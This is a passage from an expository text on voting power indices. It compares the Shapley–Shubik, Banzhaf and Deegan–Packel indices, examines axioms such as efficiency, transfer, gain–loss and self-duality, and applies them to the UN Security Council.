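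The case for shares is strongest when there is something to divide. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, calls the need for efficiency obvious when the Shapley value is used to distribute the proceeds of cooperation, but "strongly questionable" as an assumption about voting power. The sociologist James Coleman made a similar objection to the Shapley–Shubik index in 1971, arguing that a committee usually decides whether to take an action whose consequences the winners can't divide among themselves as they please. He gave the party convention as an exception, because the winning candidate has spoils to hand out to the delegations that gave their support.

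The case for influence is that it has a definite meaning even when there is no prize. Felsenthal and Machover price it with a thought experiment. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the voters, so you treat each vote as a coin toss. Under three-agent majority, your expected gain is zero. If you buy one member's vote and cast it in favour, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 and your expected gain rises to £500,000. Under three-agent unanimity, buying a vote raises the probability of passing from 1/8 to 1/4, which is worth £250,000. Under every rule, the value of a member's vote in millions of pounds equals that member's absolute Banzhaf index.

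The choice of notion can determine whether an agent's measured importance rises or falls. Suppose a three-member committee that requires all three votes adds a fourth voting member but still requires only three votes in favour. The original members' absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because each of them is now decisive whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes. Their Shapley–Shubik index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Both results are sensible, because each original member is now decisive more often but has to share any prize with one more person.

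Normalised Banzhaf values also fall from 1/3 to 1/4 here, which can mislead people who treat them as measures of influence. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost influence in the Council of Ministers according to the absolute index. Ireland's normalised value still rose, because Ireland lost less than most of the others. Rescaling doesn't distort comparisons of agents within one rule, but it makes comparisons between rules unreliable.

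### Doubts about the Shapley–Shubik index on either reading

Felsenthal and Machover once thought the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable one. In 1995 they objected to the normalised Banzhaf index because an agent's value can fall when it takes over another agent's votes. In the game [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest agent has a normalised value of 11/23, or about 0.478. If it takes over one of the agents with weight 1, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] and its value drops to 17/36, or about 0.472.

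By 1998 they had changed their minds. In this example, the agent's absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64, so the agent gains influence. But the sum of all the agents' absolute indices rises proportionally more, from 69/64 to 72/64, and dividing by that sum turns the gain into a loss. The paradox therefore comes from imposing a fixed total on a measure of influence.

In the same year, they and Zwicker found a problem with the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose proposals that pass in [3; 2, 1, 1] must also win the approval of a second chamber, consisting of a single agent 4. The second chamber doesn't change the relations among the first three agents, so the ratios of their values should arguably stay the same. The absolute Banzhaf values of agents 1 and 2 go from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/8 and 1/8, so their ratio stays 3 to 1. Their Shapley–Shubik values go from 2/3 and 1/6 to 5/12 and 1/12, so the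 ratio rises from 4 to 1 to 5 to 1. In other examples, adding a chamber reverses which of two agents has the higher Shapley–Shubik value.

Felsenthal and Machover still consider the Shapley–Shubik index the best candidate for measuring shares, but they doubt that anyone can give the notion a coherent mathematical form. There is no convincing general theory of how more than two agents bargain. Shapley got round this by listing conditions that such a theory should satisfy, which helps only those who already accept the conditions. Efficiency, the requirement that shares sum to 1, isn't enough to single out the Shapley–Shubik index. The Deegan–Packel index also satisfies it, though Felsenthal and Machover reject that index for other reasons. The Deegan–Packel index assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all are equally likely, and that each divides the prize equally among its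 members.

Even agents' expected shares don't have to be efficient, meaning that they add up to the prize, if they are subjective estimates. In work that Haimanko describes, Alvin Roth treated the value of a game as what the prospect of playing it is worth to an agent. An agent who expects to bargain as well as anyone else values a place in a unanimity game on $t$ agents at $1/t$. For $t \ge 3$, the absolute Banzhaf value of $1/2^{t-1}$ is lower. It describes agents who are all pessimistic about their own bargaining ability, so their estimates add up to less than the prize.

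One can also try to defend the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. In 1977, Philip Straffin derived it from a model in which all agents say yes with the same probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent's index is then its probability of being decisive. Felsenthal and Machover accept the derivation but object that the agents behave like clones. With a shared probability, three agents all vote the same way half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they toss fair coins. The model therefore assumes that the agents' opinions are correlated, but an index of the power that the rule itself gives them is not supposed to depend on information about their opinions.

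### What remains without efficiency

If we drop efficiency from Dubey's axioms, many indices satisfy the rest, including ones with negative values. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) identified the indices that remain under suitable conditions. They wanted to describe the prospects of different roles in a game rather than a fair division of its proceeds. Their result is for TU games, and Einy's *Semivalues of Simple Games* (1987) extended their formula for these indices to voting rules. On simple games, a *semivalue* is an index that satisfies transfer, symmetry, the dummy axiom and *positivity*, which means that no agent's value is negative.

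Every semivalue has the form

$$p_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} a_{|S|}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where the weights $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ satisfy

$$a_s \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s} a_s = 1.$$

So a semivalue adds up an agent's swings, and the weight of a swing depends only on the size of the coalition.

To see why, recall that transfer determines an index from its values on unanimity games, where the members of $T$ all get the same value and everyone else gets 0. The members' value depends only on the size of $T$. For example, agents 2 and 3 are interchangeable in $u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3\}}$ and in $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, so by transfer agent 2 must get the same value in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ as agent 3 gets in $u_{\{1,3\}}$. Repeating this argument, changing one member at a time, gives the same result for any two sets of the same size. The index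 therefore has only $n$ free numbers, one for each size of $T$. The formula also has $n$ free numbers, the weights, and different weights give different indices, so the formula covers every possible index.

The conditions on the weights come from two kinds of game. Let $w_s$ be the rule under which a proposal passes with more than $s$ yes votes. In $w_s$, an agent swings exactly the coalitions of $s$ others, so its value is

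$$b_s = \binom{n-1}{s} a_s.$$

By positivity, no $b_s$ can be negative. A dictator swings every coalition, so its value is the sum of all the $b_s$, and the dummy axiom requires this sum to be 1. The numbers $b_0, \dots, b_{n-1}$ are therefore probabilities, and choosing a semivalue means choosing, for each $s$, how likely an agent is to find $s$ others in favour.

| Index | Weight $a_s$ of one coalition | Total weight $b_s$ of all coalitions of size $s$ | $b_0, b_1, b_2$ for three agents |
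|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$ | $1/n$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | $\binom{n-1}{s}/2^{n-1}$ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The Shapley–Shubik index is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. Each of the $n$ agents gets $b_s$ in $w_s$, so their total is $n b_s$. Efficiency requires this total to be 1 for every $s$, so every $b_s$ must be $1/n$. Accepting the semivalue axioms and a fixed total of 1 therefore means assuming that an agent is as likely to find everyone else in favour as half of them. This assumption affects the ratios between agents' values as well as their total.

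The weights for different numbers of agents should also fit together, since adding a null agent should leave the other values alone. A coalition $S$ in the smaller game corresponds to two coalitions in the larger one, $S$ with and without the null agent, so the old weight of $S$ must be the sum of two new weights. If this has to hold however many null agents we add, Dubey and colleagues show that the weights must be

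$$a_s = \int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-s-1}\, d\xi(t)$$

for exactly one probability distribution $\xi$ on the numbers from 0 to 1. In other words, we draw $t$ from $\xi$ and let every other agent say yes with probability $t$. The Banzhaf index always uses $t = 1/2$. The Shapley–Shubik index uses a uniform draw, as in Straffin's model.

Some weights work for three agents but don't extend to larger games. For example, if we count only the swings an agent makes by joining a one-agent coalition, $a_1$ has to be 1/2. By the formula, $t(1-t)$ would then have to average 1/2, but it is never more than 1/4.

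*Semivalues as power indices* (2003) argues that inefficiency is not a problem in voting, because the proportions between values describe power well enough. That is true within a single rule, but switching from unanimity to majority leaves every proportion unchanged, so someone who looks only at proportions will miss the switch.

### Replacing efficiency with the gain–loss axiom

Einy and Haimanko characterise the Shapley–Shubik index without fixing the total. Their *gain–loss axiom* says that, for any two simple games $v$ and $w$ with the same agents, if some agent $i$ has $p_i(v) > p_i(w)$, then some agent $j$ has $p_j(v) < p_j(w)$. It doesn't specify which agent loses or how much. Every efficient index satisfies the axiom, because when the total is fixed, one agent can gain only if another loses. Half the Shapley–Shubik index also satisfies it, although its values add up to 1/2 rather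 than 1.

The proof uses the rules $w_0, \dots, w_{n-1}$ again. By symmetry, all agents have the same value within each rule. If this value were higher in one rule than in another, every agent would gain from switching to the rule with the higher value, which the axiom rules out. So $b_0, \dots, b_{n-1}$ are all equal, and the index must be a multiple of the Shapley–Shubik index. The argument doesn't use positivity, so with transfer, symmetry and the null property, the multiple can be any number, including zero or a negative one. Adding the dummy axiom, which gives a dictator the value 1, leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index.

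The absolute Banzhaf index violates gain–loss in the example at the start of this section, where all three agents' values rise from 1/4 to 1/2. The normalised Banzhaf index satisfies gain–loss but violates transfer.

Gain–loss is a much weaker requirement than efficiency, but it is open to the same objection. Einy and Haimanko motivate it with the idea of a struggle for power, in which some can win only if others lose. This is convincing if power is a share of something, but if power is influence, the switch to majority is a counterexample to the axiom, because it makes each member's vote more likely to matter. The axiom is mainly useful for reducing the dispute to whether a change of rules can make everyone more important, a question people can answer without mathematics.

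The proof only needs a condition weaker than gain–loss, that each agent has the same value in all the rules $w_s$. Douglas Blair and Richard McLean had used this condition in 1990. In 2001, Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano used an axiom stronger than gain–loss. It requires that when a minimal winning coalition becomes losing, its members together lose exactly as much as the other agents gain. Einy and Haimanko object that this already makes the total the same in every game, so the axiom is close to efficiency.

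### Deriving the total from smaller games

In 2025, Haimanko asked whether the Shapley–Shubik index can measure influence after all. Haimanko accepts the usual pairing of the Banzhaf index with influence and the Shapley–Shubik index with shares, and adds an objection to the pivot-based interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index. If agents vote openly in sequence, they have a reason to try to become the pivotal voter, and if they vote secretly or simultaneously, there is no pivot. The index therefore needs support from axioms, but most earlier characterisations assumed efficiency, so they couldn't answer the objection that the fixed total is artificial.

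Haimanko's new axiom compares a rule with the rules that result when one agent becomes inactive. Let $v_{-j}$ be the game in which agent $j$'s support no longer counts, so that $v_{-j}(S) = v(S \setminus \{j\})$. If no agent has a veto, every $v_{-j}$ is still a simple game. With $T$ as the set of agents who are not null in $v$, the condition is

$$p_i(v) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} p_i(v_{-j}) \quad \text{for every } i \in T.$$

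An agent's power then equals its expected power after one randomly chosen agent drops out. In three-agent majority, if agent 2 or agent 3 drops out, agent 1 is left in a two-agent unanimity game and has power 1/2. If agent 1 drops out, its power is 0. The average is 1/3, which is agent 1's Shapley–Shubik index, while its absolute Banzhaf index is 1/2.

Together with transfer and the dummy axiom, this determines every value. In the two-agent rule where either agent suffices, removing one makes the other a dictator, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. By transfer, each also gets 1/2 in two-agent unanimity. For three agents, the average calculated above gives each agent 1/3 under majority. Majority is the sum of the three pairs' unanimity games minus twice the unanimity game on all three agents. If an agent gets $x$ under three-agent unanimity, then $1/3 = 1/2 + 1/2 - 2x$, so $x = 1/3$. The values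 for larger games follow in the same way, without taking efficiency or symmetry as an axiom.

For each set $T$ and each agent in it, the condition has to hold in only one game, and the game can differ between agents. The game must have a nonzero coefficient for $u_T$ in Shapley's decomposition, because otherwise the last step gives no information about $x$. For example, when $T$ = {1, 2, 3, 4}, the coefficient is 0 in the game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}.

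It is doubtful that this justifies the index as a measure of influence. The average includes the case where agent $i$ itself drops out, which always contributes 0. In three-agent majority, averaging only over the departure of the other two would give 1/2, the absolute Banzhaf value. Including the 0 also leads back to a fixed total. If the condition holds for all agents in a game, adding up the equations shows that the total in $v$ is the average of the totals in the games $v_{-j}$, so if the total is 1 in each smaller game, it is also 1 in the larger one. This calculation does not apply directly to the weaker version, with a different game for each agent, but someone who thinks majority gives more influence than unanimity still has a reason to reject the condition.

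### The UN Security Council

If we ignore abstentions, a Security Council resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, notes that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected one by the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times by the Banzhaf index, and 2.5 times by the Deegan–Packel index. Critics and defenders of the Council can therefore each choose an index that supports their position.

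An elected member has a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are already in favour. There are $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ such coalitions, each with eight members. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each coalition a weight of $8!\,6!/15! = 1/45{,}045$, so an elected member's index is 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. By efficiency, the permanent members share the rest equally, about 0.196 each.

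A permanent member has a swing whenever the other four permanent members and at least four elected members are in favour. Felsenthal and Machover (2014) calculate in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* that this happens in 848 coalitions. Each elected member has 84 swings, so the total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. The normalised Banzhaf index is therefore 848/5,080, or about 0.167, for a permanent member and 84/5,080, or about 0.0165, for an elected one.

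The next table breaks down a permanent member's values by the size of the coalition that it joins.

| Others in favour | Permanent member's swings | Elected member's swings | Contribution to permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index | Contribution to permanent member's absolute Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210 | 84 | 0.0047 | 0.0128 |
| 9 | 252 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 210 | 0 | 0.0140 | 0.0128 |
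| 11 | 120 | 0 | 0.0220 | 0.0073 |
| 12 | 45 | 0 | 0.0330 | 0.0027 |
| 13 | 10 | 0 | 0.0476 | 0.0006 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.0667 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | 848 | 84 | 0.196 | 0.052 |

With eight others in favour, a permanent member has 210 swings and an elected member has 84, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The Deegan–Packel index gives the same ratio because it counts only minimal winning coalitions, which all have nine members here. With more than eight others in favour, only permanent members have swings, because an elected member's vote is no longer needed but a permanent member can still veto. The more weight an index puts on these larger coalitions, the larger the ratio.

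The Banzhaf index gives all swings the same weight, so the ratio of a permanent member's index to a non-permanent member's is 848 to 84, or about 10 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the coalition of all 14 other members a weight of 1/15, about 3,000 times the weight of a coalition of eight. That coalition supplies a third of a permanent member's index, and the 56 swings with 12 or more others in favour supply three quarters, which raises the ratio to about 105 to 1. Normalising the Banzhaf index can't close the gap between the two ratios, because it divides the values for both kinds of member by the same number.

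The appropriate figure depends on how likely near-unanimous support is. If the other 14 members vote by tossing fair coins, they all say yes once in 16,384 votes, compared with once in 15 under Straffin's model.

The result also depends on how the voting rule is described. Since 1946, the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover recalculate the Banzhaf index on the assumption that permanent members vote yes, vote no or abstain with equal probability, while elected members only vote yes or no. The absolute values become 0.078 for a permanent member and 0.024 for an elected one, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. Their normalised values, 0.1038 and 0.0481, have a ratio of only 2.2 to 1, because they are calculated from the raw numbers of decisive votes. These numbers are not directly comparable, since the other 14 members can vote in 82,944 ways when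 the remaining member is permanent and in 124,416 ways when it is elected.

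## Judging the transfer axiom, and what can replace it

Of Dubey's four axioms, transfer is the hardest to defend in plain words. Efficiency, symmetry and the null property are recognisable claims about importance, but transfer is an equation about the "or" and the "and" of two voting rules, and few people who compare constitutions have an opinion on whether it should hold. Malawski (2002), in *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index*, complains that the axiom is mathematically convenient but "has no natural interpretation". This matters because transfer is the only one of the four axioms that the normalised Banzhaf index fails, so without it the axioms give no reason to prefer the Shapley–Shubik index.

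### Making the same coalitions win

Dubey, Einy and Haimanko made the axiom easier to judge by restating it in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005). Start from two simple games $v'$ and $w'$. Take a set $A$ of coalitions that lose in both, make them all winning, and let $v$ and $w$ be the results. If these are also simple games, the restated axiom requires

$$p_i(v) - p_i(v') = p_i(w) - p_i(w')$$

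for every agent $i$. In other words, an amendment has the same effect on an agent's importance whatever rule it amends. Haimanko describes this version as equivalent to the original but "conceptually clearer".

To get from the restatement to the original axiom, take any two simple games $u$ and $v$, and let $A$ be the set of coalitions that win in $u$ but not in $v$. Adding $A$ to $u \wedge v$ gives $u$, and adding $A$ to $v$ gives $u \vee v$. The restatement therefore implies

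$$p_i(u) - p_i(u \wedge v) = p_i(u \vee v) - p_i(v),$$

which is the transfer axiom with its terms rearranged.

The other direction needs an intermediate game. In $v \wedge w$, the winning coalitions are those in $A$ and those that win in both $v'$ and $w'$. If we combine this game with $v'$, the maximum is $v$ and the minimum is $v' \wedge w'$. Transfer then gives

$$p_i(v) - p_i(v') = p_i(v \wedge w) - p_i(v' \wedge w').$$

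The right-hand side stays the same if we swap the two pairs of games, so it also equals $p_i(w) - p_i(w')$.

For example, adding the coalition {1, 2} to three-agent unanimity gives the unanimity game on {1, 2}. Adding it to the unanimity game on {1, 3} gives [3; 2, 1, 1]. The Shapley–Shubik values change by (1/6, 1/6, −1/3) both times. The normalised Banzhaf values change by (1/6, 1/6, −1/3) the first time and by (1/10, 1/5, −3/10) the second. This is the same violation that we found earlier by adding up values, but here we can interpret it as the same amendment giving agent 1 a larger gain under three-agent unanimity than under the unanimity game on {1, 3}.

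### One coalition at a time

The smallest possible amendment makes a single losing coalition $S$, with $s$ members, winning. Every larger coalition that contains $S$ must already win, since otherwise the result would not be a simple game. Each member of $S$ gains one swing, because the rest of $S$ now wins when that member joins. Each outsider loses one swing, because $S$ no longer needs an extra supporter to win.

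A member's new swing is for a coalition of $s-1$ agents, and an outsider's lost swing is for a coalition of $s$ agents. With the weights from the Shapley–Shubik formula,

$$\text{each member gains } \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}, \qquad \text{each outsider loses } \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

Under the absolute Banzhaf index, both amounts are $1/2^{n-1}$.

We can build any simple game from unanimity among all $n$ agents by adding its other winning coalitions one at a time, largest first. With three agents, adding a two-agent coalition raises each member's Shapley–Shubik index by 1/6 and lowers the outsider's by 1/3. Adding a one-agent coalition raises its member's index by 1/3 and lowers each of the other two by 1/6. For the Banzhaf index, each of these gains and losses is 1/4.

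| Coalition that starts to win | Resulting game | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | unanimity among all three | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| {1, 2} | unanimity on {1, 2} | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| {1, 3} | [3; 2, 1, 1] | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| {2, 3} | simple majority | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| {1} | [2; 2, 1, 1] | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) |

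The Shapley–Shubik total stays at 1 because the $s$ members of the new coalition together gain $s!\,(n-s)!/n!$ and the $n-s$ outsiders together lose the same amount. The Banzhaf total changes by $(2s-n)/2^{n-1}$, so it rises when the new coalition contains more than half the agents and falls when it contains fewer than half. Therefore, no rule has a higher Banzhaf total than simple majority, under which a coalition wins exactly when it contains more than half the agents.

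The formulas also make it easy to calculate the effect of a reform. Suppose the other fourteen members of the UN Security Council could together override the veto of any one permanent member. Five coalitions of fourteen would then become winning. Each adds 1/210 to the Shapley–Shubik index of its members and subtracts 1/15 from that of the permanent member it leaves out. A permanent member belongs to four of the five coalitions, so its index falls by 1/15 − 4/210 = 1/21, from 0.196 to 0.149. An elected member belongs to all five, so its index rises from 0.002 to 0.026, nearly fourteen times its old value.

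Under the absolute Banzhaf index, the reform hardly matters. An elected member has 89 swings instead of 84. A permanent member loses one swing and gains four, so it has 851 instead of 848 and becomes slightly more influential.

This example is also a good test of whether one accepts transfer. Overriding only one permanent member's veto lowers that member's Shapley–Shubik index by 1/15 but leaves it 847 of its 848 swings. If the Council instead required unanimity among all fifteen members, the same override would make that member a null agent, and its index would also fall by 1/15, from 1/15 to 0. Anyone who thinks that these two losses should differ has a reason to reject transfer.

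### What the axiom assumes

Transfer is easy to defend if importance means influence. Suppose that an index is the probability that an agent decides the vote, under a model of how the others vote that is the same for every rule. Each combination of the others' votes then has a fixed probability. When a rule is changed to make a coalition winning, an agent's index changes by the probability of the swing that the agent gains or loses. This change doesn't depend on the rest of the rule, so any such index satisfies transfer. The assumption that agents vote the same way under every rule is false of real committees, but it suits an index meant to measure the rule alone.

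If importance is a share of a prize, the axiom is much harder to accept, because what an agent can obtain depends on its alternatives. Under unanimity on {1, 3}, agent 1 must reach a deal with agent 3. Once {1, 2} also wins, agent 1 can play agents 2 and 3 off against each other. When {1, 2} starts to win under three-agent unanimity, agent 1 still has no choice of partner, but it shares the prize with one agent instead of two. No obvious theory of bargaining explains why agent 1 should gain exactly 1/6 in both cases.

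This is awkward for users of the Shapley–Shubik index, because Dubey's theorem requires both efficiency, which is most convincing for shares, and transfer, which is most convincing for influence. Straffin's model satisfies both axioms, but only by assuming that votes are correlated.

### Treating members of the new coalition alike

One can also keep the idea of adding a single winning coalition but weaken the axiom's requirement on how values change. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001) did this with the *symmetric gain–loss* axiom in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*. When a coalition starts to win, the axiom requires equal changes in value among its members and equal changes among outsiders. Unlike under transfer, the sizes of these changes may depend on which other coalitions already win.

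Transfer and symmetry together imply the new axiom. If a coalition wins only when it has more than $s$ agents, all agents are interchangeable. If one coalition $S$ of $s$ agents is then made winning too, the members of $S$ are still interchangeable with one another, and so are the outsiders. Symmetry therefore implies that the values of all members change by the same amount, and that the values of all outsiders change by the same amount as one another. Transfer implies that adding $S$ to the winning coalitions of any other game has the same effect on the values.

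Symmetric gain–loss does not imply transfer. Suppose an index gives every agent the square of the number of winning coalitions. Adding a winning coalition changes every agent's value by the same amount, so symmetric gain–loss holds. But the change is larger when more coalitions already win, so transfer fails.

Laruelle and Valenciano's theorem covers superadditive simple games, the rules under which two coalitions with no common member never both win. It has four axioms:

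- anonymity;
- all null agents, in all games, get the same value, which is lower than any other agent's;
- symmetric gain–loss;
- when a minimal winning coalition stops winning, its members together lose as much as the outsiders together gain.

The indices that satisfy all four have the form $a\,\varphi_i(v) + b$, where $a$ is a positive number and $b$ is any number. Normalising axioms then fix $a$ and $b$. For example, requiring an index of 0 for null agents and 1 for dictators leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index.

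Their characterisation of the Banzhaf index differs in only one axiom, which must be the last on the list because the absolute Banzhaf index satisfies the other three. The choice between the two indices then depends on whether gains and losses should cancel when a coalition starts or stops winning, which is another form of the question about a fixed total.

Malawski independently proved a similar theorem that covers all simple games as well as the superadditive ones. Its axioms are efficiency, symmetry, the null property and *uniform transfer*, which is symmetric gain–loss with the added condition that members gain and outsiders lose. The proof does not use this condition. Malawski sees the result as strong support for the Shapley–Shubik index because it combines two kinds of equity. Symmetry gives equal values to agents with the same role, and uniform transfer gives equal changes to agents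 whose roles change in the same way.

With three agents, we can calculate the values directly. Efficiency and symmetry give [3; 2, 1, 1] the values $(1-2x, x, x)$, with $x$ still unknown. Adding {1, 2} to the unanimity game on {1, 3} produces this game. Agent 1 goes from 1/2 to $1-2x$ and agent 2 from 0 to $x$. Both are members of the new coalition, so their gains must be equal:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2x = x, \quad \text{which gives } x = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

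For the general proof, suppose two indices $p$ and $q$ satisfy the axioms but differ in some games. Among these games, let $v$ be one with as few winning coalitions as possible, and let $S$ be a minimal winning coalition of $v$. Then $v$ has at least one other minimal winning coalition, because otherwise it would be a unanimity game, where $p$ and $q$ agree.

If we make $S$ losing, $p$ and $q$ agree in the resulting game, because it has fewer winning coalitions. Making $S$ winning again changes each index by one amount for all members of $S$ and by a possibly different amount for all outsiders. So in $v$, $p_i - q_i$ is constant among members of $S$ and constant among outsiders.

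Let $T$ be another minimal winning coalition that isn't the complement of $S$. By the same argument, the difference is constant within $T$ and constant outside it. Either $T$ or its complement contains some members of $S$ and some non-members, so the difference is the same for everyone. By efficiency the differences sum to 0, so they are all 0, and $p$ and $q$ agree in $v$.

The argument does not cover games whose only minimal winning coalitions are $S$ and its complement. No superadditive game has this form, but for other games Malawski needs a longer proof that also uses games with more winning coalitions. In [2; 2, 1, 1], for instance, the minimal winning coalitions are {1} and {2, 3}, and the values again have the form $(1-2x, x, x)$. If {2} also becomes winning, either agent 1 or agent 2 suffices and agent 3 is null, so the values become (1/2, 1/2, 0). Agents 1 and 3 are the outsiders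 and must lose the same amount, so $(1-2x) - 1/2 = x$, which gives $x = 1/6$ here as well.

Uniform transfer is easier to understand than transfer, but it can still be questioned. When {1, 2} joins {1, 3} as a winning coalition, agent 2 stops being null and agent 1 gains a second possible partner. These are different kinds of improvement, and it isn't obvious that they should be equally large. The normalised Banzhaf index makes agent 2's gain twice as large as agent 1's, while someone thinking about competition between agents 2 and 3 might expect agent 1 to gain more than agent 2. The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies uniform transfer, and only efficiency excludes it.

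### Passing a proposal and blocking one

Abe keeps Dubey's equation but requires it for fewer pairs of games. A *veto agent* is one without whom no coalition wins, and *veto-free transfer* is the transfer axiom restricted to games that have no such agent. To make up for the restriction, Abe adds an axiom about the *dual* of a game, which is

$$d_v(S) = 1 - v(N \setminus S).$$

A coalition wins in the dual if all the other agents together lose in the original game, so the dual's winning coalitions are those that can block a proposal. In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1 can block alone, and agents 2 and 3 can block together, so the dual is [2; 2, 1, 1]. In the dual of a unanimity game on $T$, a coalition wins if it contains at least one member of $T$. Taking the dual twice gives back the original game.

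An index satisfies *self-duality* if $p_i(v) = p_i(d_v)$ for every agent and every simple game, so that an agent is as important for passing as for blocking. Both classical indices satisfy this. If agent $i$ swings a coalition $S$ in $v$, then in the dual $i$ swings the coalition of everyone outside $S$ except $i$. That coalition has $n-1-s$ agents, and the Shapley–Shubik formula gives it the same weight as a coalition of $s$ agents.

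Abe proved that, with at least three agents, the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index on simple games that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property, self-duality and veto-free transfer. Dubey's induction can't be used to prove this directly because it involves breaking every game down into unanimity games, and in a unanimity game on $T$ every member of $T$ is a veto agent. Abe avoids this problem by working with the duals.

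Taking duals exchanges "or" and "and", because a coalition can block "$v$ or $w$" only if it can block both $v$ and $w$. If $v$ and $w$ have no veto agents, then neither "$v$ or $w$" nor "$v$ and $w$" has any, so veto-free transfer applies to these four games. By self-duality, each game has the same values as its dual, so transfer also holds for the duals of veto-free games.

These duals are exactly the games in which no agent wins alone, since an agent who wins alone in one game has a veto in its dual. In such a game, every minimal winning coalition has at least two members, and so does every union of them. The unanimity games on these coalitions and unions belong to the same class, so Dubey's induction stays within this class and determines all the values. Self-duality then gives the values of the veto-free games. In the remaining games, some agent has a veto and some agent wins alone.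 These must be the same agent, a dictator, so efficiency and the null property determine the values.

For [3; 2, 1, 1], which has a veto agent, the calculation starts with the rules "agent 1 or agent 2 suffices" and "agent 1 or agent 3 suffices". Their values are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Their maximum is the rule under which any agent suffices, with values (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their minimum is [2; 2, 1, 1]. None of these four games has a veto agent, so veto-free transfer gives [2; 2, 1, 1] the values

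$$(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) - (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6),$$

and by self-duality [3; 2, 1, 1] has the same values. With three agents, veto-free transfer applies to only 8 of the 18 simple games.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how plausible one finds self-duality. It is plausible for influence, because an agent who can change the result does so equally whether the change is from fail to pass or from pass to fail. It is much less plausible for shares. In [2; 2, 1, 1], agent 1 wins alone and so do agents 2 and 3 together, but two coalitions with no common member can't both take the whole prize. The dual of a superadditive game is superadditive only when the two games are the same. Anyone who regards only superadditive games as sensible voting rules would do better with Malawski's axioms, which never require a comparison with the dual.

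| Source | Axioms | Class of games |
|---|---|---|
| Laruelle and Valenciano | Anonymity, equal and lowest values for null agents, symmetric gain–loss, equal total gains and losses, plus a choice of zero and unit | Superadditive simple games |
| Malawski | Efficiency, symmetry, null property, uniform transfer | All simple games; superadditive simple games |
| Abe | Efficiency, symmetry, null property, self-duality, veto-free transfer | Simple games with at least three agents |

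### Counting only minimal winning coalitions

All these replacements lead back to the Shapley–Shubik index. The Deegan–Packel index, which John Deegan and Edward Packel introduced in 1978, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null property but rejects transfer outright. With $M(v)$ as the set of minimal winning coalitions of $v$, all equally likely and each sharing the prize equally, agent $i$ gets

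$$\frac{1}{|M(v)|} \sum_{S \in M(v),\; i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

In [3; 2, 1, 1] there are two minimal winning coalitions, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Agent 1 gets half the prize in either case, and agents 2 and 3 each get half of it half the time, so the values are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Agent 1 also has 1/2 in the unanimity game on {1, 3}, so it gains nothing when {1, 2} becomes winning in that game. Agent 1 gains 1/6 when the same change is made to the three-agent unanimity game, so the index violates transfer. The index also violates uniform transfer, because agent 2 gains 1/4 from the first change while agent 1 gains nothing.

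The axiom that takes the place of transfer is *mergeability*. Two games $u$ and $v$ are mergeable if no minimal winning coalition of one contains a minimal winning coalition of the other. The minimal winning coalitions of $u \vee v$ are then those of $u$ together with those of $v$, and the axiom requires

$$p_i(u \vee v) = \frac{|M(u)|\,p_i(u) + |M(v)|\,p_i(v)}{|M(u)| + |M(v)|}.$$

The proof of uniqueness is short. Efficiency, symmetry and the null property determine the values in unanimity games. Every simple game is the maximum of the unanimity games on its minimal winning coalitions, and we can merge these games one by one because none of the coalitions contains another. Merging gives the plain average of the unanimity values, whereas transfer gives an alternating sum that also involves the unions of the coalitions.

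Mergeability has the same weakness as the Banzhaf total that Dubey and Shapley used as an axiom. The weights $|M(u)|$ and $|M(v)|$ already contain the assumption that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely. If we instead weight each game by the combined size of its minimal winning coalitions, the same proof leads to Manfred Holler's index, which gives each agent its share of all memberships in minimal winning coalitions. The axiom gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

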